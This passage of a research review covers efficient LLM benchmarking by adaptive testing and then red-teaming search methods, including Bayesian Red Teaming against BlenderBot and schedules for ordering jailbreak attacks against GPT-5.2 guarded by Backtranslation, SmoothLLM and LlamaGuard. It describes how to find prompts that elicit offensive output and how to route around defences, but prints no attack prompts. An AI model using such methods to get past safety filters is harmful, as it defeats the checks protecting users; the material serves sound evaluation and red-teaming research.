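where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the model of ability 0, this means 25 correct answers plus an expected 665 from the other 950 questions, or 69 per cent.

With 50 matched questions, the standard error of that model's estimated ability is 0.28, which corresponds to about 4 points in its predicted score. The pass rate on 50 randomly chosen questions would have a standard error of 6.5 points. Part of the improvement comes from using the Rasch model, since scoring 50 random questions through it would give a standard error of about 5.5 points. All these figures assume that the fitted Rasch model is right. If its predictions for the unanswered questions are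 wrong, more matched questions may do little to correct them.

### ATLAS

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a large-scale trial of the method with a system called ATLAS. Li, Tang and colleagues took models' answers from a public leaderboard for five benchmarks: WinoGrande and HellaSwag (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and ARC (science). They discarded questions that more than 95 per cent of models got right, and questions whose results correlated only weakly with models' total scores. For each benchmark, they fitted the three-parameter model to between 3,467 and 4,680 language models and tested ATLAS on 386 to 521 others.

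ATLAS begins with the question whose difficulty is closest to zero. It then picks each next question at random from the five that are most informative at the current ability estimate. This keeps the test from relying too heavily on one type of question and makes the selection harder to predict for anyone trying to game it. Two models' tests shared only 11 to 23 per cent of their questions. However, the random choice can't be used to compute importance weights, because at each step questions outside the top five have no chance of being selected.

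The test stops once the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a threshold of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500. With the strictest threshold, ATLAS used 41 to 89 questions on average, which is 89 to 99 per cent fewer than in the filtered banks. If every question had a discrimination of 1, reaching a standard error of 0.1 would take at least 400 questions. ATLAS needs fewer because it selects questions with high discrimination. With the two looser thresholds, the averages were 30 to 37 questions, so the 30-question minimum determined the length of most tests.

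Choosing 50 questions at random shortens the test as much as choosing 50 adaptively, so using fewer questions than the full bank is little evidence that adaptive selection helps. The table gives the average error in the recovered benchmark score, in percentage points, with the average number of questions in brackets.

| Benchmark | Questions in the bank | Random selection | ATLAS, threshold 0.3 | ATLAS, threshold 0.1 |
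|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 4.9 (100) | 5.0 (32) | 4.8 (70) |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 2.1 (100) | 2.3 (30) | 2.3 (48) |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 2.4 (100) | 2.1 (30) | 2.0 (41) |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 2.6 (100) | 4.2 (31) | 3.9 (70) |
| ARC | 839 | 2.9 (100) | 3.4 (30) | 3.2 (89) |

About 30 adaptive questions came close to or beat 100 random ones on four benchmarks, but did clearly worse on GSM8K. The longer tests helped little. On ARC, tripling the number of questions reduced the error only from 3.4 to 3.2 points, while pure sampling error would have fallen by about 40 per cent. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the fitted model's predictions for questions that nobody ran. On WinoGrande, that model may have increased the error, since the plain pass rate on 100 random questions has an average error of at most about 4 points.

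Li and colleagues compare methods by an efficiency score, which multiplies a method's error by its number of questions, both relative to a test of 100 random questions. The score favours short tests, whichever method chooses the questions. Halving a random sample increases its error by only about 41 per cent, so 50 random questions would look more efficient than 100.

The results are better if the evaluator wants to estimate ability itself. With the strictest threshold, ATLAS's estimates were closer to the full-bank ability than estimates from 100 random questions on four benchmarks, and tied with them on GSM8K. But its stated precision seems too optimistic. A standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08. The errors on TruthfulQA and ARC are near this, at 0.064 and 0.084, but those on the other three benchmarks are 0.15 or slightly more.

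Two models each answered 83.3 per cent of WinoGrande correctly, but one got more of the hard questions right, so its estimated ability was 1.2 and the other's was 0.6. Li and colleagues argue that such differences are real. When they split each benchmark in half at random, rankings by ability agreed more closely between the halves than rankings by accuracy, though only slightly on most benchmarks. The correlation was 0.981 for ability and 0.943 for accuracy on WinoGrande, and 0.996 and 0.994 on HellaSwag. The difference was much larger across related benchmarks. Rankings on college and high-school chemistry correlated at 0.904 by ability and 0.439 by accuracy. This is good evidence for using ability to rank models, but someone who wants to know how often a model fails on a fixed set of prompts still needs its accuracy.

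### How much the choice of questions adds

Fitted difficulties improve the scoring of any set of questions, so a fair test has to separate that benefit from the benefit of choosing the questions. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) did this for models still in training in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, fits a two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models on each benchmark and always picks the most informative question next. They applied it to between 61 and 94 saved stages in the training of each of six models, on the five benchmarks above and MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The chosen questions ranged from very easy at early stages of training to hard at late ones.

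They compared it with plain accuracy on random questions and with abilities estimated from random questions. They measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark for the same skill, and how much measured performance fluctuated from one stage of training to the next, relative to the overall change. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Rank distance, 10 questions | Rank distance, 100 | Rank distance, 500 | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 100 | Fluctuation, 500 |
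|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank distance came from the scoring. Choosing the questions added a lot with 10 questions and almost nothing with 500. But most of the improvement in fluctuation came from choosing the questions, and with 500 questions the scoring alone gave none. Small gaps in the table may be noise, as plain accuracy had a rank distance of 15.2 with 50 questions and did worse with 100. The result still makes sense, since a developer following a training run repeatedly compares the same model with itself and mainly needs low measurement error. Fluid Benchmarking also picked far fewer mislabelled questions than random sampling, because such questions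 tend to have low discrimination.

Truong and colleagues estimated that adaptive choice needs 53 per cent fewer questions than random choice on average, and up to 86 per cent fewer, when both are scored with the Rasch model. They used 200 simulated test takers, whose answers follow the theory by construction. The average is close to the 58 per cent saving in the example with 50 and 119 questions, so it's believable when the theory holds.

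Their result on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, is harder to accept. They report that 31 adaptively chosen questions were enough for a reliability of 95 per cent, meaning that measurement error accounts for only 5 per cent of the variation in estimated ability. But 31 Rasch questions carry a total information of at most 7.75, which limits reliability to about 89 per cent when abilities have a variance of 1. Reaching 95 per cent would then take at least 76 questions.

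Normally, many models have to answer a question before an evaluator knows how hard it is. Truong and colleagues' main contribution is a way to predict the difficulty from the question's text. They trained a linear model to do this, using a numerical representation of the text from Llama 3 8B. The predicted difficulties explained the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way. This would let an evaluator add questions to a pool without running every reference model again, which would help adaptive testing because a small pool may contain no question at the right level.

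### Learning the links between questions directly

A single ability score cannot represent a model that is strong in arithmetic and weak in law. In *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) replace ability and difficulty with a neural process, a type of neural network, which they train on the reference models' results. The network takes a model's results on any subset of the prompts, along with the prompts' text, and predicts the model's results on the rest.

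A second network chooses the prompts. It is trained by reinforcement learning, trying out choices and receiving a reward for good ones. The reward for running a prompt is the resulting fall in the average prediction error on the prompts still to run. The researchers can calculate this in training because they already have the reference models' complete results. At each step, the network also receives the predicted results and their uncertainty as input. Two simpler rules, uncertainty sampling and choosing the prompt that gives the most information about the model's hidden profile, did worse because they failed to explore the pool.

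The next table gives the average error in the benchmark score, in percentage points. A plain average uses only the results of the prompts that were run, while the prediction columns also include predicted results for the rest.

| Benchmark | Prompts run | Random, plain average | Random, with prediction | Learned choice, plain average | Learned choice, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 100 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
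| HELM-Lite | 200 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| MMLU | 100 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 40 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

On every benchmark, a plain average over the learned selection has a higher error than one over random prompts. With prediction added, learned selection has the lowest error on every benchmark, but most of the gain comes from prediction. On MMLU, prediction lowers the error of random selection from 4.2 to 1.8 points, and learned selection lowers it by another half a point. On Chatbot Arena, where the data covered only six models, learned selection with prediction barely beats a plain average over random prompts.

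The chosen prompts also suit one predictor, the neural process, better than others. Li, Ma and colleagues compared the prompts with tinyBenchmarks, a published set of fixed question subsets. On MMLU, their prompts gave a lower error than tinyBenchmarks when the neural process filled in the missing results (1.3 points against 1.6), but a higher error when an item response model did (2.8 against 2.2). An evaluator who replaces the predictor may therefore have to retrain the selection.

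BayesAME, which Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) present in *BayesAME*, needs no neural network. It sorts questions into groups on which every reference model had the same score, and it assumes that the model under test has an unknown average performance θ_b in each group b. Before any testing, the expected value of θ_b is the reference models' average score in the group. The covariance between two groups is

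α · exp(−β d²/K),

where d is the distance between the two groups' lists of reference scores, K is the number of reference models, and the method learns α and β as it goes. If the reference models behaved alike on two groups, a surprising result in one changes the prediction for the other.

The method then runs the question that should most reduce the uncertainty about the full benchmark score. This is a better target than ability for an evaluator who wants the score. But the method adapts less than an ordinary adaptive test, because in a Gaussian model such as this one, the remaining uncertainty depends on which questions the evaluator has run, not on the answers. The answers influence the next choice only when the method updates α and β.

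Cordero Encinar and colleagues' BayesAME switches from active to random selection when too many questions have identical reference scores. A large group of questions with the same scores may contain some that the model under test would answer very differently, and the reference scores can't distinguish them. With random selection, the estimate starts from the plain average and corrects for groups that the sample over- or under-represents.

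They tested it on seven benchmarks, with data on 44 to 448 models for each, and it had the lowest error in nearly all cases. Its advantage grew with the number of reference models. But with half of the available reference models and pass-or-fail scores, it defaulted to random selection for MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge and MuSR. Active selection was more useful when the scores were the probabilities that models gave to the correct answer, because these are rarely identical. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models.

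### When to stop

A fixed number of questions is too many for some models and too few for others. Hofmann and colleagues tried ending a test once the standard error of the model's estimated ability was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. On HellaSwag, this took about 20 questions for one model at the start of its training and over 80 midway through.

BayesAME stops asking questions once two conditions are met. First, the estimated score must have stayed within a narrow range, half a percentage point in the experiments, over a set number of recent questions. Second, the score's 95 per cent credible interval, the range that contains the score with 95 per cent probability under the statistical model, must be narrower than a limit set by the evaluator. The experiments used limits from 0.5 to 3 points. Evaluators can choose this limit more easily than a threshold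 for ability, which has no natural unit. But the interval depends on the same assumptions as the estimate, so a misleading set of reference models could make both wrong.

New benchmarks have no calibrated question bank and often no reference results. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a stopping rule for such benchmarks, implemented in optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The tool determines when a question needs no more attempts and when the whole test can end. It is designed for questions that are run in random order, rather than selected for how informative they are, and repeated several times, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

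For pass-or-fail results, a hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the average success rate, allowing for differences between questions. Testing ends when the 97 per cent credible interval is narrower than a chosen width (5 points in the experiments) or has almost stopped shrinking. Pilditch ran nine tests of about 200 questions in full, with ten attempts per question, then checked where the rule would have stopped. The rule would have skipped 57 to 97 per cent of the attempts. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

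Such savings sometimes come with less precision than requested. When the success rate is near 50 per cent, an interval 5 points wide requires roughly 1,900 independent answers. Every pass-or-fail test stopped within about 820 attempts, so the one with a success rate near 50 per cent probably stopped because the width of its interval had levelled off.

Rare events pose a greater danger, because a long run of attempts without one makes the interval very narrow. When the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. With a uniform prior, the interval for a behaviour that never appears would fall below 5 points after about 80 attempts, or about 420 with the multiplier. If a model shows a dangerous capability once in a thousand attempts, there is still about a two-thirds chance that it will not appear in 420 attempts.

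## The case for searching the pool for failures

A red team looks for failures, and a representative sample usually contains few of them. In the earlier pool of 1,000 prompts, running 100 evenly drawn prompts would produce about six failures, while running the 100 risky prompts would produce about 50. The other 94 or so runs in the even sample help measure the failure rate but don't reveal problems for developers to fix.

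The failures also need to differ from one another. *RedTopic* (2025) defines practical red teaming as uncovering diverse vulnerabilities with a limited number of probes. *ProbeLLM* (2026) distinguishes failure cases (single inputs that produce wrong outputs) from failure modes (patterns of failures with a common cause). Fifty rewordings of one successful prompt give 50 failure cases but probably only one failure mode. A good search therefore has to stay near known failures long enough to learn from them, then move on before it collects too many near-duplicates.

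### Confident errors

The problem is older than red teaming of chatbots. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) looked for cases where a classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence. In their example, the training pictures show black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes, so the classifier may learn to rely on it and confidently label a white dog as a cat.

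Uncertainty sampling based on the classifier's own confidence runs the least confident items first, so it would run the white dogs last and miss these confident errors. The search has to learn where such errors are from graded results, because the confidence scores give little hint.

Lakkaraju and colleagues first take the items that the classifier assigned to one class with confidence above 0.65. They partition these into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and then treat the choice of group as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who must divide a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. After one draw from each group, the method chooses the group with the highest value of

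r̄ᵢ + √(2 log n / nᵢ),

where r̄ᵢ is the average reward from group i so far, nᵢ is the number of draws from it, and n is the number of draws from all groups. An error earns a reward of 1, less a small charge for the cost of labelling. The first term favours groups that have produced errors, and the second favours groups that the search has neglected. For example, ignoring labelling costs, a group with three errors in ten draws scores about 1.0 after 12 draws in total, and a group with no errors in two draws scores about 1.6. The next draw goes to the second group, despite its record.

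Each draw removes an item, so a group can run out of errors. The method therefore gives older results less weight, in proportion to how much the group has shrunk since. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, it drew often from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and rarely from white cats. When limited to selecting a fifth of the items the model was confident about, it did better than random selection, uncertainty sampling and two rules for selecting unusual pictures.

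This approach, like every method in this section, depends on errors forming clusters that can be identified from the available features. If confident errors were scattered at random, finding one would not help find the next, and no search could beat random sampling.

Uncertainty sampling can still be a good way to find errors. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) compared it with a search by Bansal and Weld that was meant to spread discoveries across the pool. That search credits each item according to its similarity to the nearest known error, so a second error next to the first adds little. On four datasets, querying the least confident items above the 0.65 threshold scored higher on Bansal and Weld's own measure because it found more errors.

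Maurer and Bennette argue that many of these errors are uninformative, because even a well-calibrated classifier should be wrong on 35 per cent of the items it labels with a confidence of 0.65. They therefore divide the number of errors found by the number the confidence scores predict. Finding 30 errors in 100 items with a confidence of 0.7 gives a ratio of 1, while finding 15 in 100 items with a confidence of 0.95 gives a ratio of 3. The second search finds half as many errors but reveals a region where the classifier is badly overconfident.

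Their own search rewards overconfident errors and penalises leaving parts of the pool far from any discovery. On the pictures of cats and dogs, its median ratio was 1.6 times that of uncertainty sampling and of the bandit method. Uncertainty sampling does worst when the model's confidence is most misleading, and all the methods did about equally well on two of the other datasets, where the classifier was most overconfident just above the threshold.

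### Bayesian Red Teaming

A chatbot does not normally provide a confidence score for whether its next reply will be offensive, so a red team has to predict this from outside. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) predicts offensive replies with a method called Bayesian Red Teaming. In the paper's chatbot tests, the judge is a classifier that scores the prompt and reply together from −1 to 1, and any score above zero counts as a failure.

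1. A pre-trained network turns each prompt in the pool into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together.
2. The red team runs 50 prompts chosen at random, and the judge scores the results.
3. The red team fits a Gaussian process to these scores. This surrogate gives every untested prompt a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ. Prompts close to a known failure tend to have a high μ, and prompts unlike anything tested have a large σ.
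4. An acquisition function combines the expected improvement in score with a penalty for similarity to the failures already found.
5. The red team runs a batch of ten prompts that score well and differ from one another, adds the results to the data and returns to the third step.

With a budget of 20,000 queries, the loop runs 1,995 times. The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results, so Lee and colleagues fit it to at most 1,000 of them, chosen to be far apart. With this limit, a full search of 116,000 prompts took three hours on one graphics processor.

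The quantity that the search tries to improve is

L(u) = score(u) − λ · similarity(u),

where similarity(u) measures how many words and word pairs prompt u shares with the prompts that have already caused failures. The red team can calculate this without running the chatbot, so the penalty lowers the predicted value of L but leaves its uncertainty unchanged.

After a reply that scores 0.9, ordinary expected improvement would give little value to a prompt with a firm prediction of 0.5, even though that prompt would probably produce another failure. Lee and colleagues avoid this by capping past scores at zero when they set the value to beat:

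b = max [min(score, 0) − λ · similarity].

A severe failure then raises the bar no more than a mild one does, and the search keeps looking for further failures.

The penalty can change which prompt comes next. Suppose λ is 0.3, similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the value to beat comes from a failure with a similarity of 0.3, so b is −0.09. One prompt has a predicted score of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.9 to earlier failures, while another has a predicted score of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.2. Both have a σ of 0.3. The first prompt has the higher expected improvement without the penalty (0.25 versus 0.18), but the second has the higher expected improvement with it (0.20 versus 0.13).

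Lee and colleagues set a target for diversity and adjust λ automatically to meet it. After each batch, they measure the word overlap among the failures. They raise λ by 1 per cent if the overlap is too high, or lower λ by about the same amount if the overlap is below the limit.

The penalty compares prompts with past failures, so it does not stop ten similar prompts from entering the same batch. To avoid this, the method takes the 200 prompts with the highest expected improvement and starts the batch with the best one. It then adds prompts one at a time, each time choosing the prompt that makes the determinant of the batch's predicted covariance matrix largest. For two prompts with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ², which is 0.19 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.96 when ρ is 0.2. Near-duplicates therefore rarely end up in the same batch.

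A variant of the method can create prompts outside the pool by replacing up to three words in a pool prompt. It uses one surrogate to predict which prompts have promising edits and another to choose the edits from replacements suggested by a language model. One pool prompt asked what the chatbot would bring to a desert island, and the chatbot answered with food and water. When the search changed "bring" to "grab", the chatbot said it would grab a gun and go to the nearest town.

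### Results on BlenderBot

The main tests ran BlenderBot-3B, an openly available chatbot with 3 billion parameters, on five pools. Two are lists of questions to ask someone, one written by the language model Bloom and the other by OPT-66B. ConvAI2 and Empathetic Dialogues contain ordinary conversation, and Bot Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) comes from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot.

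Besides random selection, Lee and colleagues included a baseline that doesn't learn from the results. It uses a classifier to score how offensive each prompt itself is, then runs the 20,000 most offensive. They also gave these scores to the search's surrogate as an extra input. The table shows the percentage of the 20,000 queries that produced a failure. The last column estimates the highest percentage that any selection from the pool could reach, based on the random failure rate multiplied by the size of the pool.

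| Pool | Prompts | Random | Search | Ranking by offensiveness | Search with offensiveness scores | Estimated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 40 |
| OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 100 |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| BAD | 63,000 | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 79 |

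On the Bloom pool, random selection found about 160 failures and the search found about 2,060. On BAD, where failures were common, the search found twice as many as random selection. The search's advantage is therefore largest where failures are rarest, provided the pool is large enough to contain many of them.

The failures the search found were also slightly more diverse than those of the matching baseline. On the Bloom pool, average word overlap was 50.8 for the search and 51.6 for random selection, where lower means more diverse. But Lee and colleagues set the diversity target just below the baseline's overlap, so this mostly shows that the search met its target. Word overlap is also a crude measure, because two prompts can exploit the same weakness in different words.

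Editing the prompts raised the failure rate much further, to 39.1 per cent on Bloom and 44.0 per cent on ConvAI2. The ConvAI2 rate is nearly seven times the maximum from selecting existing prompts. Some of these failures are doubtful, since human raters confirmed only 131 of the 224 the judge flagged in a ConvAI2 sample.

BlenderBot and the other chatbots that Lee and colleagues tested, including two built on GPT-3.5, date from 2023 or earlier. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would fail, though the comparison between methods may carry over better.

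### When learning from results beats a cheap ranking

Running 20,000 prompts through a chatbot takes far more computation than scoring a pool with a small classifier. On BAD, ranking prompts by the classifier's offensiveness scores found nearly as many failures as the search using the same scores (57.2 per cent compared with 57.5), so most of the benefit came from the scores, and learning from the chatbot's replies added little.

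Ranking and search tied at 4.8 per cent on ConvAI2, but there was hardly any room for a difference because the pool holds only about 1,300 failures and ranking had already found about 960 of them. When Lee and colleagues removed the offensive prompts from this pool and repeated the test, the two methods tied again, this time at 3.4 per cent. The highest rate any selection could have reached was about 4.6 per cent.

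The tie on BAD needs a different explanation, because the pool still contained thousands of other failures. Part of the reason may be that the classifier that ranked the prompts also judged the replies, and it scored each reply together with its prompt. An offensive prompt could therefore raise the score even if the reply was fairly harmless. To that extent, the ranking predicted the classifier's later score rather than the chatbot's behaviour.

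How much the search improves on ranking also depends on the model under test. Lee and colleagues ran 5,000 queries from BAD on the chatbots built on GPT-3.5. On Marv, a chatbot designed to be sarcastic, ranking reached 85.4 per cent and the search with the scores reached 88.1 per cent. On Friend chat, ranking reached 40.8 per cent and the search reached 52.5 per cent.

Learning from results also helped considerably on the two pools written by language models. On Bloom, the search reached 10.3 per cent without offensiveness scores and 12.4 per cent with them, compared with 7.8 per cent for the ranking. The correlation between a prompt's offensiveness and the judge's score was only 0.24 on Bloom, the lowest of the four pools for which Lee and colleagues reported it. On OPT-66B the correlation was 0.46 and the ranking alone reached 41.5 per cent, but the search with the scores still added 11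 points because the pool contained many failures.

The search without the scores reached only 11.4 per cent on OPT-66B, compared with 40.8 per cent on the same pool against GODEL-large, another chatbot. The low result may be unusual, but it suggests that a search with no prior information can settle in an unproductive part of a large pool.

Ranking can even do worse than random selection. In another test, GPT-3 continued the opening of a text, and the judge scored only the continuation for toxicity. With 10,000 queries, random selection found failures in 34.1 per cent of cases, while running the most toxic openings found them in 24.0 per cent. The search reached 50.6 per cent without the openings' toxicity scores and 59.1 per cent with them. The scores were still useful, and the surrogate could learn from the results how to use them.

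Learning therefore adds much only when the ranking predicts failures poorly and the pool still has many left to find. Using the ranking as an input to the search seems safest, because it did at least as well as the ranking alone on every pool Lee and colleagues tested. A red team can check whether the search is worth the extra complexity by using a small part of the budget to compare it with the ranking.

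A similar comparison from astronomy gives this some support. In *Active Learning for Molecular Discovery*, El-Kholy and Hayman (2026) used a fixed list of 1,434 candidate molecules, 63 of which astronomers had detected in a particular interstellar cloud. In a simulated search that started with no results, a model refitted after every five observations needed a median of 200 observations to find half of the 63. The best fixed ordering needed 332, and random selection would need about 718 on average.

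In a separate test, El-Kholy and Hayman refitted their ranking once a year on the detections known by then. Its yearly lists of the top 100 candidates contained 12 later detections in total, against 7 for the best simple ordering, but these numbers are too small to establish a difference. A rule that favoured candidates with the most uncertain predictions did worse than random, because later detections tended to resemble known molecules. This is a reason for red teams not to rely on the surrogate's uncertainty alone.

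They also found that 37 of the 101 molecules in their validation set were missing from the candidate list, so no ordering of it would have included them. They concluded that generating better candidates mattered more than ranking them. The large gains from editing prompts in Bayesian Red Teaming suggest the same.

### Later methods

Most of the newer methods generate prompts instead of selecting them, so they aren't limited to what is in the pool, but repetition becomes a bigger problem. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes attacker models that learn to write harmful prompts and then settle on a few easy types. One attacker produced several versions of a request to find out where somebody lives. Rewarding novelty did not fully solve the problem.

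They periodically retrain the model under test to refuse the attacks found so far. Old attacks then stop earning a reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. A model trained to refuse the attacks found this way also blocked nearly all of those the same attacker found without the retraining step, which succeeded 0.07 per cent of the time. The new attacks succeeded 31.28 per cent of the time against a model trained to refuse the attacks found without that step. A red team selecting from a pool could do something similar by running later batches on the retrained model, although it would then be testing a different model from the one it began with.

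Few recent methods seem to search a fixed pool of prompts the way Bayesian Red Teaming does. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) selects from a fixed library of attack methods, not prompts. *CART* (2026) uses benchmark cases as starting points for an adaptive search, and warns that the share of tests spent on each type of risk is not an estimate of how common that risk is in practice.

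Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, come closer to pool selection. Their pool is 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs, and GPT-4o writes questions about each one they select. After an initial batch of 40, they draw the next 40 at random from paragraphs similar to those on which the model under test got more than half of the questions wrong. They stop using a paragraph to find others if the ones it has already led to have an average error rate below 50 per cent.

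This search has no surrogate that estimates uncertainty, so it explores only through its initial batch and its random draws. The average error rate over eight models was 38 per cent on its questions, compared with 30 per cent on an equal number from AutoBencher, which retrieves pages by topic to build hard benchmarks. This gain is much smaller than the thirteenfold gain over random selection on the Bloom pool, but AutoBencher is a stronger baseline because it also selects for difficult questions.

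The closest successor to Bayesian Red Teaming is ProEval, from Google DeepMind. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, also use a Gaussian process, but they fit it in advance to the results of earlier models. It therefore begins with an idea of which prompts tend to fail together, whereas Bayesian Red Teaming has to learn this from its first few batches. If the surrogate predicts a severity of μ with a standard deviation of σ, the search treats a prompt as a possible failure when

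μ + βσ ≥ t,

where t is the severity that counts as a failure and β controls how readily uncertain prompts qualify. With t at 0.5 and β at 1, a prompt with a predicted severity of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.25 qualifies, but one at 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.05 does not.

ProEval can select existing prompts or have a language model write new ones based on failures already found. To avoid repetition, it samples a topic and then writes a prompt on it. Huang and colleagues report failure rates two to five times as high as those of other methods that use a language model to write test cases. That comparison doesn't show how much the search would gain over simply ranking the pool, which was often the strongest baseline in Lee and colleagues' tests.

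## Choosing attacks for a red team and prompts for a safety benchmark

Bayesian Red Teaming searches a pool of prompts. Many red teams also keep a library of published attacks that they can apply to any harmful request. With 30 attacks and 100 requests, the pool has 3,000 items, and the red team would have to rerun them all for every new model or defence. A red team with a small budget therefore has to decide which attack to try next. An organisation that builds a safety benchmark has to pick a few hundred attack prompts in advance and give the same ones to every model. Both usually base their choices on what succeeded against earlier models.

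### Which attack to try next

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* compares ways of ordering a fixed library of 30 attacks. For each request, the red team runs the attacks in the chosen order until one succeeds or five have failed. The main measure is the share of requests on which an attack succeeds. The attacks' historical success rates come from 50 requests in one dataset, and the tests use 100 requests from another.

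The models under test are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is also tested with each of three defences separately. Backtranslation infers the real request from the model's response, SmoothLLM checks how the model responds to slightly altered copies of the prompt, and LlamaGuard is a separate model that screens prompts and responses.

Four policies decide the order:

- The historical ranking runs the attacks with the highest past success rates first, whatever the request.
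- In the language-model ranking, GPT-4o reads the request, the historical success rates, and descriptions of the attacks and the model under test, then ranks all 30 attacks.
- Thompson sampling starts from the historical rates and updates them after each request.
- The ranking with feedback starts from GPT-4o's order and moves attacks up or down according to their results so far.

Thompson sampling is a method for the multi-armed bandit problem. It describes each attack's unknown success rate with a beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β, that work like counts of successes and failures. An attack with a historical success rate of p starts with

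α = 5p + 1, β = 5(1 − p) + 1,

so the history counts for as much as five attempts. Before each request, the policy draws a random success rate from every attack's distribution and runs the attacks in order of these draws. It then updates each attack that it tried:

α ← α + y, β ← β + (1 − y),

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is called the Beta–Bernoulli update. The order stays fixed during a request, so results affect only later requests.

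An attack with a historical rate of 80 per cent starts at α = 5 and β = 2, for an average of 0.71. Ten failures in a row raise β to 12 and lower the average to 0.29. That is below the 0.43 of an untried attack with a historical rate of 40 per cent, so ten results can outweigh a large difference in historical rates. Weaker attacks also have an occasional chance because the draws are random. At the start, the 40 per cent attack draws a higher value than the 80 per cent attack about 12 per cent of the time.

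The ranking with feedback changes more slowly. It gives GPT-4o's first choice 30 points, the second 29 and so on, then adds

log[(1 + successes)/(1 + failures)].

An attack that has failed 50 times without a success loses 3.9 points, so it falls only about four places.

The table gives the percentage of requests on which the first attempt succeeded, then the percentage on which at least one of up to five attempts succeeded. The figures for the two policies that use feedback are averages over five orderings of the requests.

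| Model and defence | Historical ranking | Language-model ranking | Thompson sampling | Ranking with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.0 / 99.0 | 92.0 / 99.0 | 86.2 / 99.0 | 92.0 / 99.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59.0 / 90.0 | 59.0 / 90.0 | 49.8 / 87.0 | 55.0 / 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0 / 77.0 | 39.0 / 79.0 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44.0 / 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12.0 / 62.0 | 31.0 / 67.0 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39.0 / 67.0 |
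| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27.0 / 51.0 | 27.0 / 54.0 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3.0 / 19.0 | 5.0 / 28.0 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14.0 / 34.6 |

Using feedback to choose attacks can reduce success when the historical ranking is already good. On Gemma-4-26B, Thompson sampling lowered first-attempt success from 59.0 to 49.8 per cent, probably because its random draws often put a weaker attack first. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which uses a bandit to choose among attack styles, likewise outperformed an earlier method only when the budget was large enough for sufficient exploration.

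### Outdated rankings

When attacks were tried in the order of their historical ranking, adding LlamaGuard to GPT-5.2 reduced the success rate within five attempts from 77 to 19 per cent. With LlamaGuard, the rate was already 19 per cent after three attempts, so the fourth and fifth attacks added nothing. The old order was no longer the best because LlamaGuard cut some attacks' success rates by a larger proportion than others. The attack that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the most successful.

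The ranking with feedback recovered some of the loss, reaching 34.6 per cent. At least 15.6 of the 58 points lost were therefore due to the outdated order, and a red team that kept using it would have overestimated the defence. The other 42 or so points include both the protection LlamaGuard provides and any loss that a still better order might recover.

GPT-4o's ranking alone reached 28.0 per cent under LlamaGuard, slightly more than the 25.4 per cent from Thompson sampling, so the attack descriptions were at least as useful here as feedback alone. Thompson sampling beat the historical ranking on the first attempt (5.4 per cent against 3.0) and after five attempts, but was slightly behind after three (17.6 against 19.0).

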